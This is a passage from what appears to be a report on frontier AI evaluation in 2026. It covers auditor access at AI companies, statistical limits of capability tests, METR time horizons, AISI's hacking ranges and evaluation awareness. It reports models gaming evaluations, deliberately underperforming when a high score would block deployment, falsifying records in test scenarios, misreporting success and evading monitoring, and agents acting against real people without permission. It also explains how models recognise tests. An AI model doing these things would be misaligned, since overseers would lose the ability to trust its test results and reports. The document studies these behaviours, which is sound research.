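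Apollo soon had to use that right. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment's scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, Faisal reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

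If Apollo's description is accurate, the narrowing mainly weakens clean results. One clear case of training that rewards subversion would still disprove the first claim, wherever Apollo found it. But a clean result from one part of training would be very little evidence about the rest, or about other models.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between Altman's promise and the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the first reports, OpenAI accused them of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, citing the Wall Street Journal).

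Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI didn't give details.

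Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still working out its rules, so Korbak had followed the policies as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared and that senior people supported the work. Wang's case, by their account, was not about METR. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting, had asked for that access to be removed, and reported it within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message.

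Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has published no evidence and the researchers are defending themselves. Under either account, OpenAI may have started cooperating closely with an evaluator before deciding what its staff could tell it.

The letter also urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR or limiting auditors' access. OpenAI kept working with METR, but it then required approval for many conversations between Apollo and OpenAI staff. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules could be a reasonable answer to the researchers' request for clear procedures, but they could also make employees more cautious, particularly those who remember what happened to Korbak.

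### Did the old capacity survive, or did alarm rebuild it?

Evidence from before July suggests that the testing capacity survived. Evaluators kept their staff and methods after Anthropic loosened its policy, and METR was already examining companies from the inside. When OpenAI needed someone to investigate the break-in, it could call on an organisation that had been doing related work for years. Building such an organisation in a few weeks would have been very difficult.

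Alarm over the break-in explains the deeper access better than anything in one company's policy, because access expanded at both Anthropic, which had loosened its framework, and OpenAI, which had made no comparable change. Evaluators also point to the break-in as the cause. Rivalry may have helped too, since Altman made his promise after Anthropic had made its own.

The new work also has a different purpose, because OpenAI's pilots test whether its models misbehave during training and internal use, and whether the company would notice. None of the four organisations is assigned to test whether models can hack or help with biological weapons, both central to OpenAI's capability thresholds. The same evaluators may have gained influence partly by moving away from the tests that frameworks first called for.

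The case for crediting frameworks is stronger at Anthropic. Its policy requires the risk reports that METR reviews, and Anthropic itself set the threshold that METR suggested the July models might have crossed. Without that threshold, METR could still have measured how fast AI was speeding up research, but it would have been harder to show that the results warranted attention under the company's own standards.

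None of the new access is guaranteed. The White House accord is voluntary, and under its official SB 53 framework OpenAI "may" consult outsiders but does not have to, so the company could let its pilots lapse without breaking either. Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, but they have not agreed on the details.

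## Whether tests can measure abilities beyond human experts

Most dangerous-capability evaluations depend on human experts. OpenAI bases its warning thresholds in biology on how well PhD scientists score, and METR rates software tasks by how long a professional takes to finish them. This works as long as people can do the tasks, or can at least tell when a model has done them. By December 2026, models were passing many expert-written tests, and one model had found mistakes in the experts' answers. Even evaluators who kept their staff and access through the year may find that their methods gradually stop working.

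### What a failed test can rule out

Suppose evaluators let a model try 50 times to break into a system, and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50. That falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%, so the evaluators can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 5.8%. A model with a rate just under that limit would still succeed about 580 times in 10,000 attempts, and a criminal group could afford that many attempts if each cost a few dollars. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the evaluators would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

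This calculation accounts only for bad luck on one task, attempted with the prompts, tools and computing budget the evaluators chose. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Fifty failed attempts at one of these tasks would therefore not show whether GPT-5 could do the others.

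Better elicitation can greatly raise the success rate. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark. At first, the model exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. After a project called Naptime gave it a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

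Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper ones. When a model fails a task, the evaluators may not have found the right approach, and they have no principled way to tell whether they have. Barnett and Thiergart think more thorough testing can't solve this as long as evaluators infer ability from behaviour.

They are less pessimistic about people misusing a model than about a model acting on its own. To judge misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and the chance to fine-tune it, though they lose these advantages if someone steals or publishes the weights. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator had discovered. It might also recognise a test and fail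 on purpose. Fine-tuning can help expose a deliberate failure, but it needs examples of success to train on. Evaluators have plenty of these for known kinds of software flaw, but none for kinds that no human has found.

Failures can still be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model also fails at far easier tasks. GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, does, so nobody needs 30,000 attempts to conclude that it can't break into a hardened network. Failures are weak evidence mainly for models that already do well on the easier steps, and those are the models for which a company most needs an answer. To release a model without stronger safeguards, a company with a strict framework has to show that the model is below a threshold, which requires an upper bound on its abilities.

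### Tests that models now pass

By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of its quick biology tests, but its slower laboratory trial had not settled whether they were dangerous. Anthropic said this was partly because such studies take so long that developers have more powerful models before the results arrive. It admitted that this uncertainty left it with a weak case for action by other companies and governments.

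When a more capable model appears, a reassuring result from the old model goes out of date, but a trial that found danger can still be useful because the new model will probably help novices at least as much.

Hacking tests are wearing out even faster. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack on AISI's small, weakly defended network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. These were the results:

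| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The results don't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company, but they are much more conclusive than 12 failures would have been. If GPT-6.2 Astra's runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 put its true success rate under these conditions above about 78%, with 95%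 confidence.

Success rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but the newer one needs about a third of the time and 40% of the money. AISI could keep comparing models by time and cost on this network for a while. It will also need harder targets, because a model that gets in faster and more cheaply can't necessarily defeat a stronger defence.

FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of tests on real software and hardware, already includes "Elite" challenges, none of which GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra solved. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. Its higher score on Hard than on Medium suggests that the labels are only a rough guide to what models find difficult. Evaluators who want their tests to stay hard for a year need to predict what models will find difficult, and human intuition may not help them much.

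AISI took less than eight months to replace a test that models had beaten with a much harder one, which is good evidence that it has a working capacity to evaluate models. However, the new test was too easy the first time AISI used it on the Astra models.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures models against human effort instead of setting a simple pass mark. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

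METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on every task, normally six times, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher a, while b determines how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. The model's 50% horizon is the t at which both sides equal zero.

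Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its odds are 1 to 1 at 16 hours, 2 to 1 at eight hours, and 4 to 1, or 80%, at four hours. The model therefore has a 50% horizon of two working days but an 80% horizon of half a working day. Which figure matters depends on the danger. A 50% chance might be enough for a hacker who can retry, but a model trying to avoid detection may get only one chance.

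METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year. GPT-4 could finish tasks that take a person about four minutes.

AISI has seen similar growth on its own hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that models' horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too, as Help Net Security reported in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

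In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also acknowledge that the best models are becoming harder to measure. One difficulty is that METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, so that it can find the model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Understanding AI pointed out that METR could say only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. In May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

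When there are few failures, small choices in the analysis affect the results more. In early 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for earlier models less (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that people had typically attempted each task about four times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's value instead. METR's averages also leave out people who failed, so they probably understate how hard the tasks are. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The same analysis found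 that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR's trend is therefore more reliable than its figure for any one model. The trend is more useful to a government planning for next year than to a company deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

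How long a task takes people also isn't a perfect measure of how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rose more steadily for the longer tasks they studied. METR's data contain almost no tasks that take months, so it is hard to know whether difficulty also rises steadily for those.

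### What it costs to compare models with people

Longer tasks are expensive because experts have to be paid to complete them. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 tasks that each take an expert 160 hours, and hires three experts for each task at $100 an hour. The experts would cost 30 × 3 × 160 × $100, or $1.44 million. That cost doubles if the tasks are twice as long, and it excludes writing the tasks and replacing experts who fail.

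METR could afford that. But if tasks had to grow as fast as models' horizons, a year later the same exercise would cost about $14 million, more than METR spent in all of 2024. The year after that, it would cost about $144 million, twice what donors committed to METR in the six months to August 2026.

More money wouldn't shorten the time an expert needs to finish a long task. Models' horizons double every 3.6 months, in which a full-time expert works about 620 hours. If the trend continues from a 40-hour horizon, models will reach 620-hour tasks in about 14 months. Human comparisons would then have the same weakness as Anthropic's laboratory trials, with results arriving after the model they were meant for is out of date.

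Evaluators can save money by asking experts to estimate how long a task would take. METR does this for some tasks. But people are often bad at judging how long a project will take, and a wrong estimate affects every model's result.

Evaluators also need resources to contain the agents they test. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It has since made its testing environment more secure and says more work remains. Harder tests usually have to be more realistic, and a capable agent can do more damage if it escapes the test environment.

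### When experts can't set or mark the task

Physicists have already had trouble marking a model's work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Astra reached the correct final answer on 49, at an average cost of less than $3. Several of its answers were first marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions.

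Mistakes in a test's official answers limit how well it can measure the best models. If four of 50 were wrong, a perfect model would score 92%. A weaker model that repeated the experts' mistakes could score higher. Checking only the answers marked wrong wouldn't fix this, because a mistake that the model shared with the experts would be marked right.

People found the errors in TheoPhysEval because they could still follow the physics once they had a reason to look. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so experts can mark some work that they could not have done. But if a model's answer disagreed with the official one and relied on an argument that no physicist could follow, the evaluators would not know which answer was wrong.

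Writing the questions may become difficult sooner, because an evaluator has to think of a danger before testing for it. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model trained on both text and genetic data, which might identify biological threats that no human has considered. Virologists can write hard questions about the threats they know, but a model could do badly on all of them and still be dangerous in some other way.

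These problems matter less for thresholds at or below the level of human experts, and many of the important ones are. A model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon is dangerous even if it knows no more than a good virologist. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking after experts watched it break into hardened software. For a decision like that, evaluators need to recognise only that a model has passed the threshold, not how much better it could get.

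Judging whether current safeguards are still strong enough requires a scale that extends beyond human expert ability. Protections that work for a model slightly better than human hackers might fail for one that is far better. People who want to limit how far AI may exceed human ability need such a scale even more.

### Leaving the marking to machines

Computers can already grade some answers without an expert. A program can check whether an agent has reached a protected file, and a proof checker can verify a mathematical proof that nobody has read. Tests can therefore measure abilities that no human has, as long as people can define success clearly.

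Models can exploit the gap between how a task defines success and what the evaluators meant. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and METR more than halved its estimate for GPT-5.4 after excluding cheating. Someone therefore still has to read what the model did. A program also can't tell whether advice would help a novice in a laboratory, so automated checking is much better suited to hacking than to biology.

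Scores on tests that a computer can check may also overstate a model's general ability. Developers train models heavily on tasks of this kind because right answers are easy to reward. In METR's November tests, models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

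These results also weaken the hope that AI will soon grade work that experts can't. AI graders are cheap and fast, but when real successes are rare, even a small error rate can produce as many false ones. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of 1,000 attempts. A grader that recognises all 20 but wrongly passes 2% of the failures will pass about 40 attempts, half of them wrongly.

Evaluators can measure such errors by comparing the AI grader's marks with people's, and AISI has published a statistical method for doing so, but this works only on answers that people can mark. For harder answers, evaluators have to assume that the grader stays equally accurate, which is a large assumption if it shares a developer and training data with the model it is grading. For now, AI seems most useful for choosing what people should check. METR, for example, uses models and keyword searches to flag runs for suspected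 cheating, and several reviewers then check the flagged runs.

Both methods would still need most of today's testing capacity. Security experts would spend less time scoring attacks, but they would still need to build targets like Zero Energy, define success and investigate suspicious results. Evaluators would also still need access to unreleased models, preferably without safeguards.

### Measuring effects on real research

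Evaluators could also study how much models change the work people already do, instead of writing test tasks. This is most relevant to automated AI research, where AI companies could improve their models faster than anyone can manage the risks.

In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The estimate ranged from about 1.3 times the earlier rate, a modest change, to 3 times, at which a year's progress at the earlier rate would take four months.

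This approach still relies partly on benchmarks. METR's comparison used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If those benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models, it will become harder to tell how fast research is advancing.

Company records can show more directly what models achieve at work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

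Results from real work look much less dramatic than METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time in real work with the length extrapolated from other benchmark scores. The extrapolated length was 33 times that from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times that from Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

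Naam has found a real gap, but it doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Tests with automatic scoring may be a fair guide to whether a model can attack a computer network, because such an attack has a clear goal. Records of real work are probably the better guide to whether it can automate AI research, which requires judgement about which experiments are worth running.

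However, a company can collect work records only after it has started using the model, which is too late if internal use itself creates the danger. The records also can't show whether a model could help make biological weapons, because no legitimate employee does that work.

Evaluators using this approach would need fewer test writers and more people who understand how AI research is done. They would depend even more on access, which only the company can grant. The public would depend on what the company let evaluators publish, as it did when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's estimate.

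### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal requires a measure that still works when models are better than any expert. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

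Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually came next. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, the typical probability for one token. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options.

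This has obvious advantages as a measure. The correct answers are already in the text, so no expert has to write or mark anything. Tests are cheap and quick to run. They can also keep showing improvement long after a model has beaten every human, because even an excellent model can usually predict a little better.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

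The first objection seems decisive if perplexity is the only measure. A better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a hacking benchmark from 5% to 71% without changing the model, so its perplexity can't have changed. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to its limit would then have a good reason to shift effort from text prediction to reinforcement learning, which is Kaplan's third objection, and its model could become more dangerous while its official score stayed the same.

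Gaming is probably easier to limit. A company might deliberately make its model worse at predicting the kinds of text in the test while keeping its useful skills, but an independent body could keep the test passages secret and measure the model before its later training. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so they would need a common unit, such as uncertainty per character. Even with these measures, perplexity wouldn't measure danger, because knowing that one model predicts text twice as well as another isn't enough to determine whether the better one could break into a network or design a virus.

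Perplexity could still be useful as a trigger for deeper testing, just as laws already use the amount of computing that went into a model as a trigger. Measuring it would take very little of today's testing capacity, mainly a few trusted people with access to a model's token probabilities. The experts, laboratory trials and test networks would matter once a model passed the limit and someone had to decide whether its safeguards were adequate.

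## Whether tests hold when models recognise them

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it. Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, most directly threatens tests of behaviour. Such a test might give an AI agent chances to deceive its user and record how often it does. The result is useful only if the agent would act the same way with a real user.

Tests of ability are less affected by recognition, because a model can't break into a hardened network just by realising it is a test. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on AISI's Zero Energy count whether or not the model recognised the exercise. Recognition can still inflate a score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-research test and decrypted the answers. Reviewers can catch this the same way they catch other cheating.

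Deliberate underperformance would threaten both kinds of test. A model might hide its skill in biology or hacking if it recognised that showing it could lead to extra scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Any successes would still show real skill, but evaluators could no longer treat 50 failures as 50 independent attempts, and running more attempts wouldn't help.

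### Recognising a test and mentioning it

A model may identify a test when asked, mention unprompted that it might be in one, or behave differently because it recognises the test. Only a change in behaviour distorts the test result, but people often take evidence of one of these as evidence of the others.

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked nine leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues report in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at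 work.

Li and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, ran a similar study with newer tests. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

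In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured whether a model can recognise a test separately from whether it remarks on one unprompted. They collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in real use and in tests, then asked fresh copies of the model to classify each one. A monitor searched the original reasoning for remarks about being in a safety test. Another looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model.

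| Source of GPT-5.2's transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Mentioned a safety test unprompted | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The copies recognised all but about one of the 10,000 scheming tests. In the worst case, a model that behaved badly only when it thought a conversation was real would misbehave in about one of those tests and in almost 95% of real conversations. But GPT-5.2 mentioned the possibility of a safety test in only about a quarter of the scheming tests, so it may often not have considered the question until asked.

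A model's unprompted remarks about being tested can become more common without anyone intending it. OpenAI reported an example in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), a follow-up to its 2025 work with Apollo on training models not to act covertly. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, and before any safety training, the share of safety tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

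A fall in such remarks may not be good news. In a scenario that tests whether a model will falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of that training and o3's release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped stating its thoughts about oversight.

### Whether behaviour changes

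Causal evidence requires researchers to change a model's awareness of being tested and see how its behaviour changes. OpenAI and Apollo did this in 2025 by editing o3's reasoning about tests, and found that this affected how often the model misbehaved. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn called the effect statistically clear but incomplete. It may be incomplete because deleting a model's visible remarks about tests leaves hidden awareness in place.

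Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes an experiment on whether awareness of tests made the model behave better. In 200 scenarios that were likely to make the model mention tests, researchers weakened three patterns inside it that they associated with this awareness. As a control, they also weakened five irrelevant patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Weakening one of the awareness patterns reduced remarks about tests and significantly increased misbehaviour, such as accepting authorisation that the model couldn't verify. Weakening the other two had smaller and less consistent effects. However, weakening some of the irrelevant patterns changed misbehaviour by a similar amount, so the experiment is only modest evidence that awareness was making Mythos 5 behave better. Help with weapons stayed rare throughout.

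Other experiments found little effect. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added or removed remarks about tests in models' reasoning, and behaviour barely changed. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) compared how readily 25 models complied with requests when they had reason to think someone was observing them and when they did not. The difference exceeded 1% in only five models, according to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026).

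A model's belief about what a test is for may matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that an open model, Qwen3-32B, was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with requests when it believed the test was about following instructions rather than safety. Inserting either belief into its reasoning usually shifted its behaviour in the expected direction.

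In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the same pattern in agents that run into warnings or restrictions during long tasks. Telling the agents they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's correct purpose substantially improved their results, and telling them a false purpose worsened their results. All six models studied also behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what people usually fear.

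*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the most striking result for a current model. In an environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line describing the environment as "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier. The line reveals the test's purpose as well as its existence, which may explain why it had an effect when a plain announcement in OpenAI's study did not. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but it was a direct intervention on a leading model and the effect was large.

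Anthropic's own measurements are consistent with this. Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model showed internal signs of awareness of being tested in 43% of automated behaviour tests, and that this awareness seemed to shape a concrete choice. The figure was 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell whether the published results are too reassuring or too alarming.

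### Evidence of deliberate underperformance

Underperformance on ability tests seems much rarer. Anthropic had another model search 2,440 transcripts of Mythos 5's dangerous-capability evaluations for signs of refusal or deliberate error, and researchers read the nine it flagged. In two, a helpful-only version of the model reasoned that it should not try too hard at part of a harmful task. In six, it considered refusing but made a real effort. In the last, the model declined to exploit a flaw in the scoring. None of these evaluations was critical to Anthropic's decisions under its framework. The check would also have missed a model that underperformed without leaving signs in the transcript.

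Models can underperform when they have a reason to. When an OpenAI scenario warned o3 that a high score would block its deployment, the released version deliberately answered poorly in 10.8% of runs, up from 1.7% earlier in training. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) also mentions recent results in which models did worse on tests that appeared to be about safety than on tests that appeared to be about ability. If that also happened in tests of weapons or hacking skills, a company could wrongly conclude that its model was below a capability threshold.

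### Artefacts that look like awareness

Sceptics can reasonably argue that some of this research reveals more about the tests than about the models. GPT-5.2's copies relied largely on obvious clues to identify tests, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. A model that recognises a mathematics exam shows only that it knows what exams look like. When the copies mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

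The wording of the question also matters. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when they asked where the same transcripts came from. The choice of real transcripts matters too, because every model they tested rated Claude's conversations as more like real use than GPT's or Gemini's. A study that draws its real conversations from the wrong mixture of models can therefore rank models incorrectly.

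Readings from inside a model don't settle the question either. Anthropic compared two such methods with Mythos 5's answers when asked directly, and the three agreed only weakly. Anthropic thinks the three measures may capture different kinds of awareness, or may be noisy or biased. One of the internal patterns it weakened in its experiment may also make the model friendlier and more conversational, so weakening it could change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to recognising tests.

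These objections apply most strongly to claims about how aware a model is and to rankings of models. They don't explain why adding one sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths.

### Making tests more realistic

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was least suspicious of scenarios built from records of its staff's real coding sessions. By one internal measure, these scenarios looked about as natural to the model as real work, though two other measures still distinguished them from real work.

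There may be a limit to how realistic tests can seem, because some situations that evaluators need to study, such as an agent finding evidence that other AI systems are scheming, would seem strange even if they were real. If models are equally suspicious in real emergencies, their suspicion in tests distorts the results less. Anthropic can't check whether they are, because it has no reliable supply of comparable real cases.

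AISI and METR already have much of the expertise needed to build convincing tests, but they usually lack recent records of how people use a particular company's model.

### Reading a model's internal activations

Researchers can use a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to look for signs that it recognises a test without saying so, or to suppress that awareness during the test. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add certain labels to its code more often in tests than in deployment, then used its activations to make it behave in tests as it did in deployment. This is encouraging, but a habit that researchers deliberately trained into a model may be easier to suppress than one that developed by itself.

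This method requires specialists in how models work internally and access to those internals, which outsiders almost never get unless the developer has published the weights. The lack of access already affects outside evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often. Goodfire and Transluce have relevant expertise, and their pilots at OpenAI could lead to deeper access.

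### Studying records of real use

Williams and colleagues build their tests almost entirely from real conversations rather than artificial scenarios. They take conversations with an older model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counts the bad replies to predict how common they will be after release. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

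The forecasts were useful but rough. OpenAI compared the method with its usual difficult prompts on the categories of misconduct where it could. Among those whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. The method's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It is also poor at finding rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

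Only developers hold recent private conversations on this scale. Forecasts made with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data. Outsiders can therefore do a less accurate version of this work without developers' permission, and some already study real use directly. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), Transluce examined 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset and its own staff's work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%.

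Like company work records, these conversations contain little evidence about biological weapons, so they can't replace dangerous-capability evaluations.

### Learning from incidents during development

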